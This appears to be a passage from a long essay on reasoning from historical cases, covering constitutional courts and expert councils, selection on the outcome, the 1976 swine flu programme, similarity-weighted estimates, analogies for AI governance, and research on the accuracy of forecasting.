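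Germany mostly lacks these conditions. No party has ever held two-thirds of the Bundestag, the main chamber, so parties have to bargain over judges. In July 2025 the governing coalition called off a vote on three judges after many Christian Democrats refused to support one of the Social Democrats' nominees, and the Bundestag did not fill the seats until September. The court can affect elections by banning parties, but it cannot open a case itself, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree. It has banned two parties, in 1952 and 1956. Parliament can also amend the constitution to allow something the court has ruled against. It did this in 2010 for job centres run jointly by federal and local authorities, which the court had ruled unconstitutional in 2007.

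The result of step 4 depends on the proposed council's rules. If a president appoints the experts for renewable terms, and they certify that candidates for office are scientifically competent, then Iran is a relevant warning even without clerics. If both government and opposition must agree on the members, and the members have no say over candidates, the Iranian case gives much less reason to fear for elections.

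A council of experts could still gain powers that the draft doesn't mention if it had the last word on what its powers were. Iran's constitution expressly requires the Guardian Council to confirm that candidates for president are suitable, but for parliamentary elections it mentions only "supervision". The council also interprets the constitution, and in 1991 it ruled that supervision includes approving and rejecting candidates. In 2003 it vetoed a bill that parliament had passed to limit this screening. The German court also has the last word on what the constitution means, so protection there depends on others being able to change the text and choose the judges.

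Other countries separate some of the conditions:

- Thailand's Constitutional Court is secular and its judges serve a single seven-year term. In August 2024 it dissolved Move Forward, the party that had won the most seats at the last election, and barred its leaders from politics for ten years. The judges owed their seats to legislative chambers that a former military government had chosen.
- In Poland, an ordinary parliamentary majority can elect the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. From late 2015 a new majority took control of it, partly by electing judges to seats that were already filled. But the Tribunal did not choose who could stand for parliament, and the governing party lost power after the 2023 election.
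- Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court can strike down laws that it finds contrary to Islam. It has no say over who may stand, and governing parties have lost elections there, although the army has interfered too much in Pakistani politics for this to be clean evidence.

The Thai case suggests that an unelected body can keep popular challengers out of power without religion or renewable terms. In Poland, the rulers captured the court and voters could still remove them, as one would expect if control over candidates is the important factor. Pakistan has a religious veto without control over candidates. Across these cases, knowing who picks the members and whether the members decide who can run is more useful for prediction than knowing whether a regime is called a "theocracy". A handful of chosen cases can't give a base rate, and religion may still matter in other ways, for example by making people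 readier to accept the council's decisions. But a critic who cites Iran against the proposal has to argue from its appointment rules and its power over candidates, and a supporter can't dismiss Iran just because the new council would be secular.

The supporter's German example needs the same scrutiny. In December 2024, with Poland and Hungary in mind, German legislators wrote the number of constitutional court judges and their single twelve-year term into the constitution. They left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could change. Someone who copies Germany's constitutional court without the two-thirds rule may end up with a court closer to Poland's.

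Changing the outcome in step 1 changes which cases are relevant. If the worry is that an elected government could not carry out its programme, Germany becomes a useful warning, because that outcome requires only a veto and judges willing to use it. In November 2023 its constitutional court struck down the transfer of 60 billion euros to a climate fund, and the governing coalition broke up a year later over the budget. "Harmful to future generations" is also a much vaguer standard than most of the German constitution, so it might give the experts as much discretion as Iran's clerics have when they decide whether a law conflicts with Islam.

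### When nobody has tried anything like it

Bodies similar to the proposed council have at least existed. Suppose the proposal also requires each member to publish forecasts of what every law will do, and removes members whose forecasts prove poor. No country appears to have had a veto body of this kind, so there is no record of how the feature its supporters care about most works in practice.

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster argued in the late 1980s that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a major reform. Social science can sometimes identify one effect of a change, but a large reform has many effects, which may work against one another and alter what people want. No existing theory can add them all up over decades.

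Elster thought that experiments would not solve the problem either, because a small or short trial differs from the reform itself. He took an example from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on democracy. In aristocratic societies, couples who defied custom by marrying for love were unusually headstrong, and they faced hostility from everyone around them. Opponents of marrying for love could point out that these marriages often went badly, but that was poor evidence of what would happen once everyone married for love.

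Cooperatives raise the same difficulty, as Elster recognised. A worker-owned firm in a capitalist economy can attract people who like that way of working, while people who don't can take jobs elsewhere. Mondragon's success may depend partly on this, and a country where workers owned every firm would lose that advantage. A temporary trial of the expert council would mislead in another way, because members who wanted it made permanent would have a strong reason to behave unusually well during the trial.

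Elster concluded that people should defend major reforms mainly on grounds of justice. His argument applies to opponents as much as to supporters, because if nobody can predict where the council would lead, a critic can't confidently predict that it would end like Iran.

Supporters can reply that a new system may combine mechanisms already seen separately. The US Congressional Budget Office publishes forecasts of bills' costs and checks the accuracy of its past economic forecasts. Constitutional courts show how a veto works. Neither has both parts of the proposed council, but together they may seem to provide precedents for both.

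But the parts can interact. A forecaster without a veto has to wait and see what a law does, whereas a council member with a veto can block any law whose effects are hard to predict, and then nobody can ever check the forecast. Rewarding members for accurate forecasts could therefore lead the council to veto bold laws and pass predictable ones. Studying the budget office or the German court could not reveal this problem, because it arises only when the same people both forecast and veto. Working through each member's incentives, as here, might reveal it in advance, but other problems could still go unnoticed.

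Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 joined an elected president, familiar from the United States, to a cabinet that parliament could dismiss, as in France. Parliament could bring down a chancellor without agreeing on a successor. The president could issue emergency decrees, and could dissolve parliament if it objected to them. From 1930 parliament had no stable majority, and these powers together let chancellors govern by decree with the president's support. In 1932 parliament passed five laws, and the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

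Elster's later work gives another reason for caution. He came to think of mechanisms as common causal patterns that help us explain events afterwards but often don't let us predict them, because we don't know what will trigger which pattern. Some children of alcoholics drink heavily and others don't drink at all, and either reaction makes sense in hindsight. Likewise, a council that loses a public fight with parliament might become timid or more determined to assert itself.

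People have sometimes designed an untried rule from a known mechanism and got roughly what they wanted. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution blamed part of Weimar's collapse on majorities that could agree to dismiss a chancellor but on nothing else. They therefore allowed the Bundestag to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a replacement, a rule with almost no record in national government. The Bundestag has removed one chancellor that way, in 1982, and failed in one other attempt, in 1972. West Germany also had fewer parties and a growing economy, so it is hard to say how much of its stability came from the rule. But the drafters had predicted that parliament would stop dismissing chancellors without replacing them, which the text of the rule nearly guaranteed. That prediction was much narrower than one about the long-run effects of a whole constitution.

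## How can cases be gathered and weighed without fixing the answer in advance?

A critic of the proposed council of experts can cite Iran and Thailand, and a supporter can cite Germany and Pakistan. Both already know how their examples turned out. Choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain or predict is called *selection on the outcome*, and it can make a feature with no effect look like a cause.

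### Choosing cases by how they ended

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives a clear example from research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible reasons, such as the idea that low-paid, obedient workers attract foreign investors.

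Geddes scored each developing country on repression. A country scored 1 if its unions were free and strikes were fairly common, as in India and Jamaica, and 4 if the government banned or completely controlled unions, or if violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria. She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, more repressive countries grew faster, and repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a much wider set of developing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

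Choosing to study East Asia came close to choosing fast-growing economies. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. The East Asian result can easily mislead, because a researcher who chooses cases by region doesn't seem to be choosing them by outcome.

Geddes showed that slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, which nobody could have learned by studying only the five successes. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, because her simple comparison left out everything else that affects growth.

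Another of Geddes's examples is closer to arguments about regimes. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that military pressure from abroad contributed to nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol thought a revolution needed. Eight times, one of these countries lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Revolution followed within 20 years only once, in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any recent defeat. Skocpol had included some countries without revolutions at other points in her argument, and Geddes accepted that a different measure of foreign threat might change the count.

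A study's end date can also determine its result. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years of unusually low rates, and suggested that politicians and rival groups would learn to control inflation. By 1973, Chile had hyperinflation. Someone tallying the results of the Arab uprisings would have counted Tunisia as a democracy in 2015 but might not have in 2022.

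Cases chosen for their outcomes are still useful for working out how those outcomes came about. A detailed history of Venezuela can suggest that it matters who controls the electoral authority. To test that idea, a researcher needs countries chosen without regard to their outcomes.

### Missing failures and copied regimes

Studying every available case doesn't always solve the problem, because some cases may have disappeared. Geddes imagines a military innovation that sixteenth-century states had to adopt or be conquered. By the eighteenth century every surviving state would have it, so a study of all of them could not show that the innovation had mattered.

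Survivorship also distorts any count of the regimes in power on a given day. Suppose equal numbers of regimes lasting 8 years (typical of military rule) and 23 years (typical of party rule) began each year. On any given day, about 74 percent of the regimes in power would be the longer-lived kind (23 out of 31), although they made up half of those founded. Someone who judged autocracy by today's autocracies would think it more durable than it is. A list of every regime that began in a certain period avoids this bias. Supporters of worker-owned firms need a similar list of firms, because Mondragon is much easier to find than a cooperative that closed after two years.

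A long list can also contain many copies of one case, such as the communist governments that the Soviet Union helped bring to power in eastern Europe. Soviet influence is also visible in how they ended. Communists in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania all lost their monopoly on power within about a year of one another, once Moscow had made clear that it would not send troops to save them. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases such a group is worth:

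independent cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If r were 0.3, Niemietz's 26 socialist countries would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. That value of r is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent evidence.

Treating all 26 as a single case would go too far. Yugoslavia, for example, broke with Moscow in 1948 and remained a one-party state for four more decades, so it is at least partly separate evidence. The same correction applies to the cases that defenders of market democracy cite. The United States and its allies occupied both West Germany and Japan while those countries adopted democratic constitutions, so the two successes are not independent.

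### Fort Dix and the flu of 1918

Officials seldom have time to build a data set, and they often have an analogy in mind before anyone asks for one. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for people in this position. According to War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight*, they wanted to stop early assumptions and analogies from becoming answers. Their procedure has four main parts:

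1. Separate what is known from what is unclear and what people merely presume.
2. List the likenesses and differences between the present situation and the past one. May wanted at least three points of each.
3. Trace the story of the issue. Asking "what's the story?" brings out how people came to worry about something, which "what's the problem?" tends to hide.
4. Ask what new fact would change your mind.

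One of their cases was the American swine flu programme of 1976, which Neustadt had already investigated for the government with Harvey Fineberg, a physician. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) recount in *The Swine Flu Affair* that many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill that January. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, including the dead man. Experts believed a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which was then estimated to have killed 20 million people. Officials mentioned 1918 at a press conference, and NBC showed old photographs of people in masks. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

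Sorted by the first step of the procedure, the evidence in early March looked like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with swine flu, and there had been one death | Whether the virus would spread outside the camp | A flu virus with such different surface proteins always causes a pandemic |
| Blood tests pointed to many more infections in the camp | How deadly it was, which no laboratory could test | Pandemics come every eleven years |
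| Investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else | How many victims of 1918 had died of pneumonia that antibiotics could now treat | Old flu viruses return after a few decades |

Even some of the known facts were approximate. Neustadt and Fineberg report that as many as 500 recruits may have caught the virus, whereas *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives a figure of more than 200. David Sencer directed the CDC in 1976.

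Little evidence supported the items in the third column. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, inferred the eleven-year cycle from pandemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which provide only two intervals. He admitted this was "perhaps simplistic". The cycle also didn't fit the 1918 pandemic, the one everyone feared, which came 28 years before the 1946 one.

The outbreak resembled the 1918 flu in some ways. The virus seemed to be the same type, it spread from person to person, and it infected young soldiers. But doctors now had antibiotics, the only man who died had gone on a hike while sick, and an ordinary strain caused all the new flu cases at the camp.

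Anyone tracing the story would have come across the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when few Americans were vaccinated before the virus reached them. Health officials had been holding workshops on how to do better next time, which helps explain why they wanted to act fast. Both pandemics were also much less deadly than the one in 1918, so they were obvious cases to consider alongside it.

The record that officials relied on also had a gap of the kind Geddes describes. Since the 1920s, nobody had reported swine flu in so many people who had had no contact with pigs, but small outbreaks could have died out unnoticed. Officials knew much more about viruses that had caused pandemics than about viruses that had briefly infected people and disappeared.

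The fourth step comes from Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's vaccine advisers, who asked what information might make the group change its mind about vaccinating everyone. His colleagues avoided answering. He also suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic had clearly begun. Others replied that people needed their injections before the autumn, since flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate.

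An answer to Alexander might have been "no outbreak anywhere by September". Monitoring over the summer found only scattered cases, but vaccination still began on 1 October. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kill.

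The officials may still have been right to prepare, because a small chance of another 1918 could have justified a large effort. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise them for deciding more than they had to in March and for making no arrangements to reconsider. This seems fair, since the factories needed an early decision but the clinics did not. The case doesn't test the procedure, though, because Neustadt and May chose it knowing that the programme had gone badly, and the same steps might have made officials hesitate in a year when the pandemic did arrive.

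### Weighting cases by similarity

A list of likenesses and differences doesn't say how much each past case should count. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, consider a doctor who wants to predict how a treatment will turn out. Hardly any past patients match the new one in age, sex and heart condition, but averaging over all patients would ignore those differences. The doctor can instead count every patient and give the more similar ones more weight:

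estimate = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

For each past case, x is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and s is the case's similarity to the new one, which determines its weight. If all cases have equal weight, the estimate is the ordinary base rate. If only exact matches have weight, it is the rate in the narrowest possible class. Other weights give something in between.

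Suppose an elected government proposes to transfer most of a country's firms to their workers. A critic and a supporter compare the proposal with three invented regimes:

| Past regime | Became a dictatorship | Critic's weight | Supporter's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: a single party took over most firms | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: an elected government took over the oil industry | Yes (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
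| C: an elected government helped workers buy some firms | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Estimated chance of dictatorship | | 87% | 47% |

The critic's estimate is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 87 percent, and the supporter's is (0.2 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 47 percent. Equal weights would give 67 percent. The critic thinks the scale of the takeover matters most, so A resembles the proposal more than C does. The supporter thinks elections and worker ownership matter most. The formula shows exactly where they disagree, but to determine who is right they would have to go back to the mechanisms that produced each outcome.

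Billot and colleagues proved that anyone whose estimates meet two conditions, along with some technical ones, is in effect using similarity weights. The first is that the order of the cases must not affect the estimate. The second is that when two sets of cases are combined, the new estimate must lie between the estimates from each set. If the estimate is 30 percent based on the European cases and 60 percent based on the Latin American cases, it can't be 70 percent based on all of them. (The proof requires at least three possible outcomes, and separate work deals with yes-or-no questions like this one.) To get the simple formula above, they also assume that the outcomes are interchangeable, so the weight of a case can't depend on how it ended. A supporter breaks this rule by deciding that Venezuela was never a close comparison because it became a dictatorship.

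The second condition fails when people learn from the cases themselves which features matter. Someone who studies Thailand and Poland may conclude that control over candidates matters more than religion, and will then have to change the weight of Iran and every other case. Billot and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also warn against using the formula with very few cases, because a single past regime would give an estimate of 0 or 100 percent whatever its weight. They think researchers should estimate the weights from past data, but three regimes are far too few for that.

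Copied regimes can distort the result too. Suppose regime A imposed its system on two neighbours, which also became dictatorships. If each neighbour gets the same weight as A, the critic's estimate rises from 87 to 94 percent and the supporter's from 47 to 58. Dividing A's original weight among the three would leave both estimates unchanged.

### Precedents for governing AI

People who propose rules for AI also have to choose among precedents. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with four earlier technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already citing them, and partly because they differ from one another in important ways.

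| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

These precedents had mixed results. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them, and one of them, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption for years, but determined users abroad still obtained it, and the weak versions that companies made for export left security flaws that lasted decades. Biologists voluntarily paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules.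 In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in defiance of his country's regulations.

Vermeer concluded that the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear agreements are a useful model. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, genetic engineering may be a better guide, and encryption is a warning about trying to control things that people can copy.

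This is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles most, because it shows which facts would change the answer. But some entries in the table depend on where Vermeer drew the boundaries. For example, genetic engineering counts as having no military use only because the report treats biological weapons separately and describes policy as it stood around 1975. The four technologies also differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference made some easier to govern.

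Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, took a single precedent and reviewed 43 works that draw on it. Many critics say the comparison fails because AI is software with uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose. Hatz replies that several common uses of the comparison do not need the two to be closely alike:

- It supplies concepts. Some writers have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI systems.
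- It supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Plans for AI that lock in one country's lead may fail for the same reason.
- It makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

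A difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters little when a writer borrows a concept or makes a bold proposal, because neither is a prediction. It matters more for a warning, which predicts an outcome and so depends on the same mechanism operating in both cases. The failure of the 1946 plan is also a single case with several possible causes, including Cold War tensions and American secrecy. This literature also uses "nuclear" somewhat broadly, with some works discussing arms races and others the safety of power stations.

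Hatz describes the search openly, which lets readers see who might be missing. The review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so an author who studied nuclear history in detail and found nothing worth recommending would not appear among the 43. Hatz does discuss critics from outside the sample, but the review is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of how often it proves useful.

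### Choosing before looking

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by writing down the reference class, the features that matter and their weights before they look at outcomes. But Gisselquist observes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that many political scientists admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and building the comparison afterwards.

People already know how famous regimes turned out. To limit the effect of that knowledge, a researcher could ask a colleague to describe each regime as it was in its first year, remove the names, and have other people score how similar each one is to the proposal. Some scorers will still recognise the Soviet Union, but fewer will recognise Benin. Describing only the first year also leaves out outcomes that may come later, such as a ban on rivals.

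Reporting several estimates also helps. In the example with three regimes, estimates of 47, 67 and 87 percent show the reader that the result depends heavily on the choice of weights. The researcher can then state which weights would reverse the conclusion. Here the estimate falls below 50 percent only if C has more weight than A and B together. A reader who finds that implausible can reject the supporter's figure without deciding on exact weights.

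Finally, opponents should be able to propose cases, because they have a motive to find the ones a researcher missed. A socialist might add Britain's 1945 Labour government to Niemietz's list, and Niemietz might add Venezuela to a list of elected socialists. Both sides would have to accept any case that fits the written definition, even ones they dislike. They would also need to search for the remaining cases that fit, since opponents trading examples tend to pick the worst disasters and the best successes and overlook governments with unremarkable results.

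## How well do people reason and forecast from past cases?

Irrelevant similarities to a past case can change the advice people give, and simple procedures can improve their forecasts somewhat. Researchers have shown this mostly with small decisions, or with questions that have many precedents and are soon settled, so their results may not apply to a new system of government.

### Irrelevant similarities

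In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis in which a totalitarian state threatened a small democratic neighbour. One version contained small reminders of the Second World War. Refugees fled in boxcars, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, and the American president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. Another version contained reminders of Vietnam. Refugees fled in small boats, the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war, and the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful American action.

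The name of a briefing room doesn't affect whether intervention would work. There were few students, and their advice had no consequences, but Gilovich found the same tendency in people judging their own field. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. If people judge political proposals the same way, a critic could make a plan for worker-owned firms seem more dangerous by calling the elected managers "commissars".

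Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether an analogy changed someone's opinion or the opinion came first. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Americans who favoured war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) tested whether these analogies had shaped decisions in Congress and concluded that members mainly used them to justify positions they held for other reasons. Schuman and Corning found a similar divide among the public over the later war in Iraq, for which 84 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans chose Vietnam as the better analogy.

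Analogies may still have some effect of their own. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* mentions a study in which historical analogies in public messages shifted support for a foreign policy by about 7 percent. That could decide a close vote, but it is much smaller than the gap between the parties over Iraq.

### The decision to fight in Vietnam

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that analogies do more than justify decisions. In his account, leaders use them to work out what kind of problem they face, what is at stake, and which responses are likely to succeed. His main evidence comes from 1965, when President Johnson began bombing North Vietnam and sent large numbers of American troops to the South. Three past cases dominated the discussion:

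- **Munich, 1938.** Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a larger war followed. Officials concluded that giving way to an aggressor makes things worse.
- **Korea, 1950.** American troops saved South Korea from a communist invasion, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border.
- **Dien Bien Phu, 1954.** Vietnamese forces defeated a French army there, and France gave up its war in Vietnam.

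Munich gave officials a reason to fight but no guidance on how to fight. Khong thinks Korea gave them both. It suggested that intervention could succeed, but that attacking North Vietnam too heavily would bring in China. Johnson increased the bombing gradually and rejected the more aggressive plans that some of his military advisers wanted. Khong argues that the memory of Korea explains why Johnson chose the more limited approach, since a general wish to stop communism would have been consistent with either one.

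Khong also relied on records of private meetings and on interviews with former officials. If analogies were meant only for the public, officials would have had little reason to use them among themselves. American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* describes a National Security Council meeting in July 1965 at which George Ball, the undersecretary of state, opposed sending more troops. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied by comparing the situation to "our own indolence at Munich", and nobody questioned the comparison.

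Ball had already questioned the comparison with Korea. In a memo of October 1964, he pointed out that the United States had fought in Korea with a United Nations mandate, many allies and a stable South Korean government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. South Vietnam had a weak government and was fighting rebels inside its own territory. These differences mattered because they affected whether American troops could achieve the same result. Ball thought the French defeat was a better guide, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered in a memo that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war and the United States was not.

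Khong makes a good case that analogies influenced the decision, but it isn't conclusive, because officials also use analogies to persuade one another in private. They also had current reasons to fear China, which bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The Korean analogy was partly right. China sent roughly 320,000 troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, mostly engineers and anti-aircraft crews, so the danger of a wider war was real. But the analogy misled officials about whether they could secure the South, which fell in 1975.

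### Listing analogies before forecasting

Lodge and Ball each had a favourite analogy, but forecasters might do better if they had to list several and compare them before drawing a conclusion. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested a simpler procedure than Neustadt and May's. An expert reads a short description of a conflict, lists as many similar conflicts as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches each one's outcome to the most similar possible outcome of the new conflict. The researchers then use the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

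They used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and two countries' quarrel over a dam. Experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. The article that Green and Armstrong published in 2007 gives the same main results:

| Method | Correct forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
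| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, where the expert had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that unaided experts did little better than chance. Their high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28 percent) than their low-confidence ones (41 percent).

The gain from structured analogies is encouraging, but the test covered only eight conflicts. The procedure helped most with the dam dispute, where accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent. Without that conflict, the averages would be about 29 percent for unaided judgment and 39 percent for structured analogies. Only 23 forecasts met the conditions for the 60 percent figure. Experts also weren't randomly assigned to methods, and when people tried the procedure but could think of no analogies, the researchers counted them as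 unaided forecasters. Perhaps experts who can recall several similar conflicts know more to begin with.

The number of analogies seemed to matter. Experts who thought of only one were right 38 percent of the time, barely better than the 34 percent for experts who tried to find analogies and couldn't. Experts who thought of two or more were right 56 percent of the time. Someone who judges socialism only by Venezuela is much like the experts with one analogy.

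Experts often ignored their own evidence. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies the expert had listed. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, whereas the researchers' rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. This supports choosing in advance how to weigh cases and then sticking to that method.

Green and Armstrong also used all the analogies for a conflict, as in Billot and colleagues' formula. Choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity rating gave 39 percent accuracy, compared with 46 percent for using each expert's closest analogy. The difference is too small to settle which method is better, but it shows that adding more cases to a weighted average doesn't always help.

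### An hour of training

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues used these tournaments to test whether training improves political forecasts. They randomly assigned volunteers to a training course or to no training. The course lasted less than an hour and covered reference classes, averaging different estimates, updating on new evidence, and common errors in judging probabilities.

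Questions were specific and had deadlines, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Forecasters gave probabilities and could revise them until the question closed. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

score = 2 × (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* uses the example of whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose power by the end of 2016. A 20 percent forecast would have scored 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, because Assad stayed in power. If he had fallen, it would have scored 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

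Trained forecasters did better in all four years, by about 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent. A 10 percent improvement would reduce an average score of 0.40 to 0.36. This gain is modest but impressive for an hour of training. The study is stronger evidence than the one on structured analogies because it randomly assigned forecasters and repeated the comparison over four years, with between about 210 and 400 forecasters each year.

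It is less clear how much of the gain came from using reference classes. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each forecast they explained. Forecasts based on comparison with a reference class were more accurate than the others. But people chose which principles to tick, and they may have used reference classes mainly when good ones were available. Forecasts tagged "post-mortem", a review of past mistakes, were less accurate, probably because people review their mistakes after doing badly. Also, in the first year, the group that took a course on scenarios improved by 11 percent, about the same as the 10 percent for the group that took the course on probability. The scenario course taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst outcomes, which is closer to an inside view.

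The researchers later added lessons on political science, such as how to analyse leaders' interests and the influence of international institutions. Forecasters who said they had used those ideas were no more accurate. But forecasters still need some political knowledge to choose a sensible reference class. The 743 participants in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which covers the first two years, already had above-average political knowledge and intelligence.

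### What a railway will cost

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has turned the outside view into a routine budgeting method. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planners had forecast, and overruns averaged 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads.

His method, *reference-class forecasting*, has three steps. A planner finds a class of similar finished projects, works out how far each one went over budget, and raises the new estimate enough to cover a chosen share of those overruns. For guidance that the British government adopted in 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI used 252 projects:

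| Type of project | Past projects | Increase that covers half of past overruns | Increase that covers four-fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

In 2004, reviewers applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The basic estimate was £255 million, which the planners' own allowance for risk raised to about £320 million. Using the rail figures, the reviewers multiplied the basic estimate by 1.57, giving a budget of about £400 million with an 80 percent chance of not being exceeded. The city dropped much of its planned tram network and opened a single line in 2014, at a cost of £776 million. That line followed a different route from the one in the estimate, so its final cost is not a fair test of the forecast.

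In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared the method with two standard techniques on real projects and found that it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. But a more generous budget can raise the cost it is meant to predict, because managers who know that extra money is available may spend it.

Reference-class forecasting can correct planners' estimates regardless of why they were wrong. Flyvbjerg thinks some planners are honestly optimistic and others understate costs to win approval. Raising the cost estimate corrects for both, provided someone other than the planners chooses the reference class. This would be useful in politics too, since people who propose a new system also want it approved.

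Political systems lack most of the conditions that make the method work. A railway has a final cost in pounds, and planners record a forecast of that cost before construction begins. Flyvbjerg could separate rail from roads because he had dozens of each, and he has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects. He didn't need projects identical to the Edinburgh tram because railways tend to have similar problems, such as unexpected ground conditions and design changes. It is much less clear that a proposed council of experts would have the same problems as Iran's Guardian Council or Germany's constitutional court.

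### Can language models do better?

Language models have learned from far more history than any expert can read, so they might suggest cases that people overlook. *Past Meets Present* (2025) tested several models on finding historical events similar to a given event. Human judges rated many of the analogies as good, but the models sometimes invented events or relied on stereotypes. The answers improved when a model criticised and revised them itself.

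This study measured whether the analogies seemed apt, not whether they led to accurate forecasts. Past regimes are hard to use as a fair test of forecasting, because a model asked what will happen to Venezuela in 1999 was probably trained on text that says what happened. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, the best models on it were still less accurate than the best human forecasters, but the gap was narrowing and may since have closed. Doing better than people on ForecastBench would not show that models can forecast the fate of a new political system, because its questions are about specific events and many have answers within months.

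### From forecasting tournaments to new constitutions

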